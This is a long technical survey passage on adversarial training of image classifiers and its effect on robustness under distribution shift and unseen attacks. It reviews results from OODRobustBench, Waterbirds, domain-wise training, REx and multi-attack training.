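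Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 points across the five tasks. It gave the best accuracy on corrupted images on every task except PneumoniaMNIST, where the nonrobust-only model also stayed accurate under corruption. Features that a tiny attack can reverse may therefore survive ordinary corruption, in which case removing them brings no benefit. On the other four tasks, the nonrobust-only models fell to slightly above chance, much as the standard models did, which supports the view that the nonrobust features were the fragile ones.

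This result is better than the one on ImageNet, where adversarially trained models mostly did worse than standard ones on corrupted images. But it may overstate the benefit of adversarial training, because Mouton and colleagues did not train a standard model with augmentation aimed at these corruptions. They acknowledge that such a model could shrink the gap. The omission is serious because a ResNet-50 trained on Gaussian noise beat the adversarially trained models in the ImageNet comparison by Taori and colleagues.

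The study also used only artificial corruptions and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Images from another hospital's scanner could differ in ways that these corruptions don't reproduce. The main comparison averages over all the corruptions, so large gains on noise could hide losses on contrast. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 gave similar results, but the study checked this only on ordinary test images.

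### When the surviving feature is the wrong one

Adversarial training selects for robust features, whether or not they are core. Some spurious features are robust, such as the background in Waterbirds, which is hard to disguise with a small attack. The fine texture of a tissue sample might be a core feature, but it is brittle because a tiny change can disguise it.

A small example shows how this can help or hurt. Suppose a classifier uses two independent features, each with a variance of 1 within a class. The first has class means of +1.0 and −1.0, and the second has class means of +0.3 and −0.3. The best linear classifier weights each feature in proportion to its class mean, so the weaker one gets 0.3/1.3, or 23% of the total weight.

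An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 can move both features by 0.25 towards the other class, which leaves class means of 0.75 and 0.05. The best linear classifier against this attacker gives the weaker feature 0.05/0.80, or 6%, of the weight. At a budget of 0.3, the weaker feature would get no weight.

Now suppose that one feature is spurious and its link with the label reverses in the test data:

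| Test data | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the training data | 85.2% | 84.6% |
| Weaker feature is spurious and reverses | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| Stronger feature is spurious and reverses | 19.2% | 16.4% |

Adversarial training lowers the score on familiar data by 0.6 points, whether the weaker feature is spurious or core. On shifted data, it raises the score by 2.8 points if the weaker feature is spurious and lowers it by 2.8 points if that feature is core.

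Training against an ℓ2 attacker would not change the weights' proportions in this example. The most damaging ℓ2 change is proportional to the weights, so it shrinks both class means by the same fraction, and the weaker feature keeps its 23%. This holds because the features are independent within each class. If they are correlated, ℓ2 training can be worse than ℓ∞ training.

### Why attacks can favour spurious features

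Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed a linear model that predicts a number from core and spurious features. The core features determine the answer, apart from some noise, and the spurious ones are only correlated with them. The best standard model therefore gives the spurious features no weight. With an attacker, the loss for weights θ becomes

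L = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

Here σ² is the model's mean squared error without an attack, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. The norm ‖θ‖_q is the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attack, the ordinary length of the weight vector for an ℓ2 attack, and the sum of absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attack.

To see what this does, suppose the spurious feature is an exact copy of the core one in the training data. Then σ does not depend on how the model divides its weight between them, but the penalty does:

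| Weights that give the same predictions | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the core feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ on each | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| ⅓ on a spurious copy three times as large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When a model uses both the core and the spurious feature, an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker must divide the perturbation budget between them, so training against these attacks encourages the model to use the spurious one. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full budget, so spreading the weight across features gives no protection. But if the spurious feature has a larger scale than the core one, the same budget disturbs it proportionally less, and ℓ∞ training also encourages the model to use it.

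Moayeri and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with two core and three spurious features. A larger budget increased reliance on spurious features under ℓ1 and ℓ2 training, and under ℓ∞ training when they scaled the spurious features up. When they weakened the correlations in the test data, performance dropped more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the core ones.

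They also tested 20 ImageNet models: ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, each with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training at five budgets. The clearest evidence comes from two tests that replace the background:

- **ImageNet-9.** This test pastes objects onto backgrounds from the same class or from a random class. The accuracy lost with random backgrounds was larger than for standard training in nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models. A ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard one.
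- **Waterbirds.** The background matched the bird in 95% of the training pictures and half of the test pictures. The gap between matching and mismatching pictures was larger than for standard training in all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the final layer, so the networks' internal features still came from ImageNet.

These results agree with the theory about how ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training differ. The evidence from ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects taken in homes, is weaker. Moayeri and colleagues divided each model's accuracy on shifted images by its ImageNet accuracy. The ratio was roughly constant on ImageNet-C but lower for adversarially trained models on ObjectNet. They concluded that adversarial training hurts only when a shift breaks spurious correlations.

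However, dividing by ImageNet accuracy does not fully correct for a weaker model. In the earlier invented example of effective robustness, both models lay exactly on the line for standard models, yet their ratios would be 0.44 and 0.24. ObjectNet also changes viewpoints and rotations, so a low score there may not be due to the background.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green so that the tint partly predicted the class, then trained networks on them. When the tint predicted the class in the same way in the test images, a stronger correlation gave higher accuracy under attack. Relying on a spurious feature can therefore make a model harder to attack, so adversarial training can encourage that reliance.

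### Separability and bias

Wang and colleagues, in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, looked for the conditions under which this trade-off disappears. Their data have one core attribute that always matches the label and one spurious attribute that matches it with probability ζ, the bias. Each attribute produces a feature with a Gaussian distribution around μ or −μ. With variances and correlations in a matrix Σ, the feature's separability is

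m = μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

and a larger m means that a classifier can tell the two values of the attribute apart more easily.

Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes at every step, so the analysis uses a two-stage version instead. The first stage fits a linear classifier to clean data. The second uses that classifier to perturb every training example once, then fits a new classifier to the perturbed examples. The perturbation moves the class means towards each other, as in the example with means of 1.0 and 0.3. Both classifiers are then tested on balanced data, where the spurious attribute matches the label half the time.

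With strong bias and a spurious feature that is easier to separate than the core one, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce accuracy on the balanced data. ℓ∞ perturbations can raise it in two situations:

- The bias is moderate. This gain appears over a wide range of separabilities.
- The bias is strong, but the core feature is easier to separate.

The role of bias can be understood through class means. A spurious feature centred on ±1 that matches the label 65% of the time has a mean of only 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 in the label's direction, while a core feature has a mean of 1. An ℓ∞ perturbation of a given size therefore removes a larger fraction of the spurious feature's mean. When the spurious feature matches the label 95% of the time, its mean is 0.9, and the core feature has almost no advantage.

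Simulations with two features matched the theory, and so did ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the data at every step. But all the data were synthetic and all the classifiers were linear. Wang and colleagues say that separability is hard to measure in real images, so nobody can yet use their conditions to predict whether adversarial training will help on a particular dataset.

### Guarantees close to the training distribution

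If a shift is small enough, a model's resistance to attack guarantees that it will perform well on the shifted data. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) proved results of this kind in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, measuring the shift by the Wasserstein distance between distributions. In the strictest version of this distance, P and Q are within r of each other if images from Q can be paired with images from P, each used in proportion to its probability, so that no pair differs by more than r.

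If paired images also have the same label, the guarantee follows almost at once. Each test image is one of the changes that an attacker with budget r could have made, so

average loss on Q ≤ E_P[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ r} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The right-hand side is the loss that adversarial training minimises, averaged over the distribution P. A second version of the theorem limits the root-mean-square change instead, so a few images can change more if others change less.

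Training uses a finite sample, and this makes the actual bound much weaker. Suppose that attacks of size 2r change the model's loss by at most κ on average over the training images. For ℓ∞ changes, Yi and colleagues bound the difference between the training loss and the loss on any distribution within r by

κ + M √( [ (2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · log 2 + 2 log(1/p) ] / n )

with probability at least 1 − p. Here d is the number of pixel values, D is the largest ℓ1 distance between two images, M is the largest possible loss and n is the number of training images.

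For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, and a training budget of 8/255 gives r = 4/255. Even if D were 1, the exponent would be above 8,000, and no dataset could make the second term small. The theorem gives a reason to expect some benefit near the training distribution, but not a usable limit on errors.

Most natural shifts would fall outside the permitted distance. Yi and colleagues give ImageNet-R as an example, because turning a photograph into a cartoon changes most of its pixels. Waterbirds also falls outside it, because the share of birds on mismatched backgrounds rises from 5% in training to 50% in the test set. At least 45% of the test pictures would therefore have to be paired with training pictures that have a different background or a different bird, and those differences are far larger than 8/255.

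The direction of a change matters as well as its size. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) created images of letters from known settings for font, position, size and rotation. They attacked a classifier and searched for the image closest to each attacked one that those settings could produce. It was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image in a direction that real letters do not vary in. Attacking the settings instead produced realistic letters that the classifier still got wrong, and training on these improved accuracy on unattacked images. This training requires a good model of how the data vary, which is much harder to obtain for photographs.

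### Gains beyond the guarantee

In experiments by Yi and colleagues, adversarial training often helped with changes much larger than the theorem covers. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the corrupted version at the highest severity:

| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast | Mean of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.82% | 34.75% | 67.03% | 36.83% | 57.75% |
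| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 94.93% | 70.39% | 51.08% | 19.49% | 71.00% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.48% | 80.18% | 41.00% | 16.10% | 73.78% |

ℓ∞ training raised mean accuracy by 16 points but lowered accuracy on fog by 26 and on lowered contrast by 21. This matches the frequency pattern that Yin and colleagues found. Increasing the budget raised the mean at first, then lowered it as the loss of clean accuracy outweighed the gain in stability.

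Yi and colleagues also report a gain on ImageNet-C, from 14.97% with standard training to 36.26% with ℓ2 training. The first figure looks too low. In the comparison by Taori and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 scored 41.59% on a similar set of corruptions, and a ResNet-34 should not be so far behind. The adversarially trained models of Yi and colleagues scored about as expected from other studies, so most of the apparent gain may come from a faulty baseline.

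The gains on text were smaller and less consistent. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, while perturbing the lists of numbers that represent its input words. When trained on short film reviews by experts and tested on longer reviews by the public, the model scored 91.50% with ℓ2 adversarial training and 90.06% with standard training. On sentence similarity, adversarial training helped when the test sentences came from a different news source but slightly hurt when a model trained on video captions was tested on image captions.

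### Attacks shared by a whole domain

Invariant learning tries to remove spurious features by comparing several sources of data, called domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), its best-known method, looks for an internal representation on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain. If grass predicts "cow" in one domain but not in another, a classifier that relies on grass can't be optimal in both.

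Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that IRM resembles a modified form of adversarial training. For small budgets, ordinary adversarial training adds approximately this penalty to the standard loss:

ε · E‖∇ₓL‖

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Their version, domain-wise adversarial training, applies one shared perturbation to every image in a domain, so the penalty for each domain becomes

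ε · ‖E[∇ₓL]‖

Adversarial training that perturbs each image separately penalizes the average size of the loss gradients, while training that applies one shared perturbation across a domain penalizes the size of the average gradient. If two images have gradients of +1 and −1, the first penalty is 1 and the second is 0. A shared perturbation can raise the loss only in directions that matter across the domain, and Xin and colleagues argue that these often correspond to a common background. They proved that the penalty in the practical version of invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the square of a reweighted form of the second penalty.

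They tested the methods on two datasets with mostly correlation shift, Colored MNIST and NICO (objects in different surroundings), and two with mostly diversity shift, PACS (different artistic styles) and Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras in different places):

| Training | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
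| Domain-wise adversarial | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |
| IRM | 70.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 42.0% |

Ordinary adversarial training did slightly worse than standard training under correlation shift and equally well or slightly better under diversity shift. This matches the direction the theory predicts, but the differences are small, and the one on NICO is about the size of the reported uncertainty.

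Domain-wise training beat standard training by about ten points on Colored MNIST and by less than one point on each of the other three datasets. It requires a domain label for each training image. With a single training domain, its advantage on Colored MNIST shrank to 0.2 points.

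## Resistance to attack when the images or the attack change

Adversarially trained models usually keep some resistance to attack when the images or the attack differ from training, but lose a large part of it. In tests of several hundred models, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 to 27 percentage points on shifted images and 18 to 42 points under unseen attacks. A model's robust accuracy on ordinary images predicts well how it resists the same attack on shifted images, but predicts much less well how it resists an attack that warps the image.

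### How OODRobustBench works

Most of this evidence comes from OODRobustBench. The final version, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, covers 706 models and about 60,700 evaluations. Of these models, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The other 15 were trained on CIFAR-10 against other kinds of attack or for accuracy on corrupted images. Li and colleagues took 187 of the 706 models from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves.

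The tests of dataset shift apply the attack used in training to 23 kinds of shifted images: the 15 standard corruptions, the four natural shifts for ImageNet described earlier, and four natural shifts for CIFAR-10. The four CIFAR-10 shifts are two newly collected test sets, a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs, and CIFAR-10-R, which contains shrunken renditions from ImageNet-R.

A model's overall score gives equal weight to corruptions and natural shifts. Write R for robust accuracy, i for the corruption type, s for its severity and j for the natural shift:

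R_corruption = (1/75) Σ_i Σ_s R_(i,s)

R_natural = (1/4) Σ_j R_j

R_shifted = (R_corruption + R_natural) / 2

Each natural shift therefore counts for an eighth of the score and each corruption type for a thirtieth, so a bad result on CIFAR-10-R lowers the score almost four times as much as an equally bad result on fog.

Every model needs 80 attack runs, one for each severity of each corruption, one for each natural shift and one for ordinary images. AutoAttack would take too long, so Li and colleagues used MM5, which is about 32 times faster. On ordinary images, MM5's results differed from AutoAttack's by an average of 0.16 points. They also compared the two attacks on shifted images for ten models, and MM5 overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

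In the tests of unseen attacks, the images are ordinary but the attack changes. There are six attacks:

- An attack with the training norm and a larger budget, such as ℓ∞ 12/255 for a CIFAR-10 model trained at 8/255.
- An attack with a different norm, such as ℓ2 0.5 for the same model.
- ReColor, which shifts the colours.
- StAdv, which slightly warps the image.
- PPGD and LPA, which limit the change by LPIPS, an estimate of how different two pictures look to people.

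The score is the mean over the six attacks. This overstates the model's robustness, because a real attacker could try all six on each image and keep whichever one works.

### How far robust accuracy falls

The first two rows below are average drops over all the models in each group, and the others describe the most robust listed model in each group:

| | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
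|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop, shifted images | 18 points | 20 points | 27 points |
| Average drop, unseen attacks | 18 points | 42 points | 22 points |
| Best model: robust accuracy, ordinary images | 70.7% | 85.0% | 59.8% |
| Best model: robust accuracy, shifted images | 44.4% | 60.8% | 23.6% |
| Best model: robust accuracy, unseen attacks | 35.8% | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Best model: clean accuracy, ordinary images | 93.2% | 95.5% | 78.9% |
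| Best model: clean accuracy, shifted images | 76.0% | 80.0% | 45.8% |

The 42-point drop for ℓ2 models is partly due to harsher tests. The unseen attacks on these models include an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255, which can change a CIFAR-10 image by up to (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74 in ℓ2 norm, about 3.5 times the ℓ2 budget used in training.

Some shifts also reduce robust accuracy much more than others. The average robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models fell by 38 points on CIFAR-10-R, 32 under changed contrast and 30 in fog. Fog and contrast are also the corruptions on which adversarial training tends to reduce clean accuracy.

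Robust accuracy falls on shifted images partly because models classify fewer of them correctly even without an attack, but the images they still classify correctly are also easier to attack. The best ImageNet model resists attack on 76% of the ordinary images it classifies correctly (59.8/78.9), but on only 51% of the shifted images it classifies correctly (23.6/45.8).

### The linear trend

Li and colleagues plotted each model's robust accuracy on shifted images against its robust accuracy on ordinary ones. For most of the shifts, the points lay close to a straight line, with R² above 0.9. (R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.)

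They also fitted one line to the average over corruptions and another to the average over natural shifts. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, one line has a slope of 0.64 and an intercept of −6.30, and the other has a slope of 0.79 and an intercept of −4.16. The best model, with 70.7% robust accuracy on ordinary images, should therefore score

0.64 × 70.7 − 6.30 ≈ 38.9

0.79 × 70.7 − 4.16 ≈ 51.7

The mean is about 45%, close to the measured score of 44.4%. The weakest model in the main table, a fast one-step model by Wong and colleagues, has 43.3% robust accuracy on ordinary images. The same calculation gives 25.7% for this model on shifted images, close to the measured 25.3%.

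Li and colleagues conclude that the models with the highest robust accuracy degrade the most under shift. That is true in percentage points but not as a share of what the model started with:

| | Best model | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, ordinary images | 70.7% | 43.3% |
| Mean over shifted images and unseen attacks | 40.1% | 25.0% |
| Drop | 30.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Share kept, overall | 57% | 58% |
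| Share kept, shifted images | 63% | 58% |
| Share kept, unseen attacks | 51% | 57% |

Overall, the two models keep almost the same share. The stronger one keeps more on shifted images and less under unseen attacks.

The linear trend means that models with higher robust accuracy on ordinary images necessarily lose more points on shifted images but keep a larger share of their robust accuracy. For a model with robust accuracy x on ordinary images, averaging the two lines gives 0.715x − 5.23 on shifted images. The drop is therefore 0.285x + 5.23 and the share kept is 0.715 − 5.23/x, both of which increase with x. Each extra point on ordinary images brings about 0.7 points on shifted ones, so the returns are constant, although Li and colleagues describe the larger drops as diminishing returns.

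The trend may look tidier than it is because the researchers trained most of the 706 models themselves, using a few related methods. When they removed weaker models, R² fell considerably for noise, fog, contrast and CIFAR-10-R, so the line is least reliable for the best models under those shifts.

Robust accuracy under the training attack predicts robust accuracy under some unseen attacks better than others. It works fairly well when the unseen attack uses a larger budget or another norm, with R² above 0.7 in every group, and it also predicts resistance to ReColor. But for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, R² is close to zero for StAdv and LPA, so progress on the usual leaderboard is almost no guide to resistance to those two attacks.

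### What the predicted ceilings assume

Setting x to 100 gives a ceiling, which is the score of a hypothetical model that resists every attack on ordinary images. On shifted images, the two lines for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models give ceilings of 57.7% and 74.8%, with a mean of 66%. The ceiling is 71% for CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models and 43% for ImageNet models. Under unseen attacks, the ceiling is 52% for both CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ and ImageNet models, and 35% for CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models.

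These are extrapolations well beyond the data. The best ImageNet model had 59.8% robust accuracy on ordinary images, so the 43% figure depends on the same line continuing for another 40 points. It also depends on future models coming from methods similar to those in the collection. A new method could produce models above the line, and Li and colleagues present the ceiling as a reason to look for one.

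On CIFAR-10, the ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy estimated by Bartoldson and colleagues is a more sensible limit than 100%. At 90% on ordinary images, the average line predicts 59% on shifted images. It predicts about 47% for the current RobustBench leader, which has 73.71% robust accuracy on ordinary images. Running the benchmark on that model would be an easy way to test the extrapolation.

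Even without an attack, the best ImageNet model classifies only 45.8% of the shifted images correctly, so robust accuracy can't rise far above the predicted ceiling unless models also become better at recognising shifted images.

To find methods that might beat the prediction, Li and colleagues measured how far each model lies above or below the line. This is effective robustness again, with robust accuracy in place of clean accuracy. Most of the usual improvements move a model along the line rather than above it:

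- **Extra data.** Adding synthetic images to the training of a WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy from 57.2% to 66.2% on ordinary images and from 35.9% to 42.8% on shifted ones. Its distance above the line grew only from 0.3 to 0.7 points.
- **Data augmentation.** Of five advanced methods, only TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen change to each image, did better relative to the line than simple random cropping.
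- **Network design.** Among four designs trained on ImageNet, a vision transformer did best, at 1.5 points above the line. A ResNet-152 was 1.3 points below it.

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) trains small networks to copy the predictions of a larger robust one, and reports better OODRobustBench results than rival methods under both dataset shifts and unseen attacks. Given the trend, a network with higher robust accuracy on ordinary images should do better on shifted ones anyway, so its distance from the trend line would be more informative than its raw score.

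### Accuracy on shifted images without resistance to attack

Models trained to handle corruptions can be much more accurate on shifted images and still have almost no resistance to attack. Li and colleagues tested two leading models from RobustBench's corruption leaderboard, CARD-Deck and PLAT. CARD-Deck uses compressed networks. PLAT, from Kireev and colleagues, uses adversarial training to handle corruptions rather than attacks.

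| CIFAR-10 model | Clean, ordinary | Clean, shifted | Robust, ordinary | Robust, shifted | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% | 27.9% |
| ResNet-18, PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-18-2, CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

PLAT's accuracy on the shifted images is almost 16 percentage points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training with the same network design, but an attacker can reverse practically all of its correct predictions. PLAT and CARD-Deck are better choices for someone who only needs to classify damaged photographs, but neither is useful against an attacker with the standard budget.

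Clean accuracy can also fail to reveal a large drop in resistance to attack. HAT, a variant of adversarial training meant to lose less clean accuracy, ranks 22nd on ordinary images but 57th when the ranking includes distribution shifts and unseen attacks. The robust accuracy of one HAT model fell by 46 points under Gaussian noise, 43 under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise, compared with average drops across models of 9, 12 and 8.

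The HAT model and a model trained with adversarial weight perturbation have nearly equal clean and robust accuracy on ordinary images, but on shifted images their robust accuracies are 35.1% and 38.2%. Clean accuracy would not have predicted this gap, because the models' clean accuracies averaged over all the dataset shifts are 69.4% and 69.8%.

The linear trend predicts an overall score of 38.3% for this model, 3.2 points above its actual score. The three noise types account for the whole shortfall. Their excess losses of 31, 37 and 30 points lower the average over 15 corruptions by about 6.5 points, and the overall score by half of that, or about 3.3 points.

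HAT itself may not be the cause, since three other HAT models, including one that also used synthetic data, did not collapse. The same problem appeared consistently in models trained with the augmentation methods AutoAugment and IDBH, which suggests that some image operation they share could be responsible. Li and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

### New domains and a new hospital

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, tested larger changes of source. They trained ResNet-50 networks on several domains at once, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and then attacked them on a domain that was absent from training. The adversarially trained models learned from an equal mixture of clean and attacked images. The ℓ∞ budget was 2/255, a quarter of the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the robust accuracies below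 are under AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Standard training: clean, new domain | Adversarial training: clean, new domain | Adversarial training: robust, training domains | Adversarial training: robust, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (artistic styles) | 80.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| OfficeHome | 58.9% | 52.2% | 52.3% | 34.0% |
| VLCS | 74.6% | 69.2% | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 44.1% | 27.5% | 52.9% | 4.0% |
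| Camelyon17 (tissue from hospitals) | 93.6% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |

Models with standard training had less than 1% robust accuracy on every new domain, so adversarial training helped. On Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue images, the network trained on images from four hospitals kept 61% robust accuracy on images from a fifth and lost only about two points of clean accuracy there. TRADES gave higher robust accuracy than the mixture on the training domains of all five datasets and on all five new domains, which agrees with the trend in OODRobustBench.

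Terra Incognita is the exception. On pictures from cameras in new places, the adversarially trained model classified 27.5% correctly and resisted attack on only about one in seven of those. Robustness can therefore almost disappear in an unseen domain, although Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that it carries over.

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on the new domain in all five datasets. This conflicts with the domain experiments of Xin and colleagues, in which ordinary adversarial training matched or slightly beat standard training on PACS and Terra Incognita. Different attack strengths or other training settings may explain the disagreement.

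Alhamoud and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and averages the predictions. If the top class gets probability p_A and the next one p_B, no change with an ℓ2 length below

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the prediction, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The guarantee applies to the image in front of the model, whatever its source, though it does not guarantee that the prediction is correct.

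On PACS, the average radius shrank by about 6% in the unseen domain, and at the unseen hospital it shrank by about four times as much. Visual similarity between domains did not predict how much the radius shrank. Photographs were the PACS domain least similar to the others by a standard measure, yet the guarantees transferred to them best.

### Were the unseen attacks strong enough?

In OODRobustBench, a model trained with hypersphere embedding ranks 70th on ordinary images but 3rd overall. Hypersphere embedding normalises the inputs and weights of the last layer so that the scores depend only on the angles between them. On shifted images, the model does slightly worse than the trend predicts. Its higher overall rank comes entirely from unseen attacks, where its robust accuracy is 46.2% and the trend predicts 30%.

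That could be a real advantage, but there are good reasons to suspect that the attacks failed to find adversarial examples. A method that changes the scale of the scores can weaken an attack that follows gradients, as happened with the cat-and-dog classifier when its scores were multiplied by 1,000. Li and colleagues checked MM5 carefully against AutoAttack but report no comparable check for four of the six unseen attacks (StAdv, ReColor, PPGD and LPA).

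The other methods that do unusually well raise similar doubts. MM5 slightly overestimated robust accuracy for two models, so the researchers attacked those models with a stronger version of MM5. One model used MMA, which is 10.7 points above the line under unseen attacks. The other used DyART, which has the third-highest score under unseen attacks among the 20 models in the main table. Adaptive smoothing has the highest score, but it combines two networks, which can also make gradients less useful.

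The scores may still be right. Running the four attacks for longer, adapting them to each defence and reusing adversarial examples made against a similar network would help to check them. Until someone does this, the jump from 70th to 3rd is weak evidence that hypersphere embedding protects against unseen attacks.

### Training on several attacks

An average over attacks can look respectable even when one of them nearly always works. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 against a single attack and tested them on 12:

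| Test | Trained on ℓ2 0.5 | Trained on ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.1% | 85.5% |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 70.0% | 59.4% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.4% | 51.0% |
| ReColor | 33.7% | 56.3% |
| StAdv | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Average over 12 attacks | 44.3% | 48.7% |
| Worst of 12 attacks for each image | 0.1% | 1.3% |

On average across the 12 attacks, the models resist nearly half the time, but an attacker who can choose among the attacks succeeds on almost every picture.

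A model fine-tuned on each new attack as it appears tends to lose its resistance to earlier ones. Dai and colleagues trained a model against an ℓ2 attack, then fine-tuned it on StAdv alone. Robust accuracy under StAdv rose from 2.1% to 54.5%, but under the ℓ2 attack it fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. Further fine-tuning on ℓ∞ attacks restored resistance to the ℓ2 attack, but robust accuracy under StAdv dropped to 11.2%.

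Training on all the attacks from the start avoids this problem but takes much longer. With four attacks (ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor), training on the worst one for each image gave 37.4% accuracy against the worst of the four. It took 61 hours, compared with about nine for ℓ2 training alone. Picking one attack at random for each batch took 13 hours and gave 30.8%.

Dai and colleagues also proposed a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's scores. It comes from a bound on the difference between the losses under two attacks:

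L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · average(d₁ + d₂) + D

Here d₁ and d₂ are the largest distances the two attacks can move an image's scores, M limits how quickly the loss changes with the scores, and D shrinks as the number of images grows. Reducing either distance tightens the bound. But training can only measure the distance for a known attack, so the bound gives no guarantee against an unseen one.

Adding the penalty to ℓ2 training raised StAdv accuracy from 2.1% to 48.2% and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points, though training took twice as long. In a separate comparison, a weaker penalty gave only 17.4%. The StAdv search used 20 steps, compared with 100 on CIFAR-10 in OODRobustBench, so a longer search might lower the StAdv accuracies.

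Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, treated each attack type as a separate domain and borrowed a method called REx from research on domain shifts. It adds the variance of the losses across attacks to their average:

L = mean(L₁, …, L_k) + β · variance(L₁, …, L_k)

If one model has losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0 against three attacks, and another has a loss of 1.0 against each, both have a mean loss of 1.0, but the variance is 0.5 for the first and zero for the second. REx therefore favours the second model, even though it is worse against two of the attacks.

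They tested REx with two ways of training on several attacks. "Average" uses unaltered images and three attacks, one of them an ℓ2 attack by Carlini and Wagner. MSD takes whichever of an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ step does the most damage at each point in the search. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | No attack | Worst of all attacks | Worst of the attacks that no model trained on | ReColor | StAdv |
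|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 80.8% | 16.9% | 28.9% | 50.5% | 12.1% |
| Average | 80.0% | 14.2% | 16.9% | 24.5% | 4.0% |
| Average + REx | 76.8% | 23.5% | 27.9% | 63.5% | 31.8% |
| MSD | 78.6% | 16.5% | 27.4% | 56.0% | 17.6% |
| MSD + REx | 77.4% | 19.6% | 30.3% | 58.2% | 22.7% |

The worst-case columns leave out one especially strong attack, under which every model scored below 6%.

REx improved both methods, but much of the headline gain from 16.9% to 23.5% comes from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which was used to train the "average" models but not the ℓ∞ model. Against the attacks no model trained on, ℓ∞ training alone did slightly better than "average" training with REx. The gains on ReColor and StAdv are better evidence of resistance to unseen attacks, because no model trained on either.

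Li and colleagues later tested MSD with REx, and it did slightly worse than ordinary ℓ∞ training. Its robust accuracy was 26.2% on shifted images, compared with 30.2% for ℓ∞ training, and 26.1% under unseen attacks, compared with 27.9%. The disagreement with the original experiments is smaller than it looks, because REx aims to improve the worst case, while OODRobustBench averages over attacks. Li and colleagues also did not test "average" training with REx, the combination that had the best worst-case result in the original experiments.

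### Fine-tuning pretrained models

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports a later benchmark of adversarial fine-tuning on models pretrained on large datasets. It covers 1,440 configurations, combining 40 networks, two adversarial training losses, three fine-tuning procedures and six small datasets. Training used ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255, and testing used unaltered images, common corruptions, and AutoAttack under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

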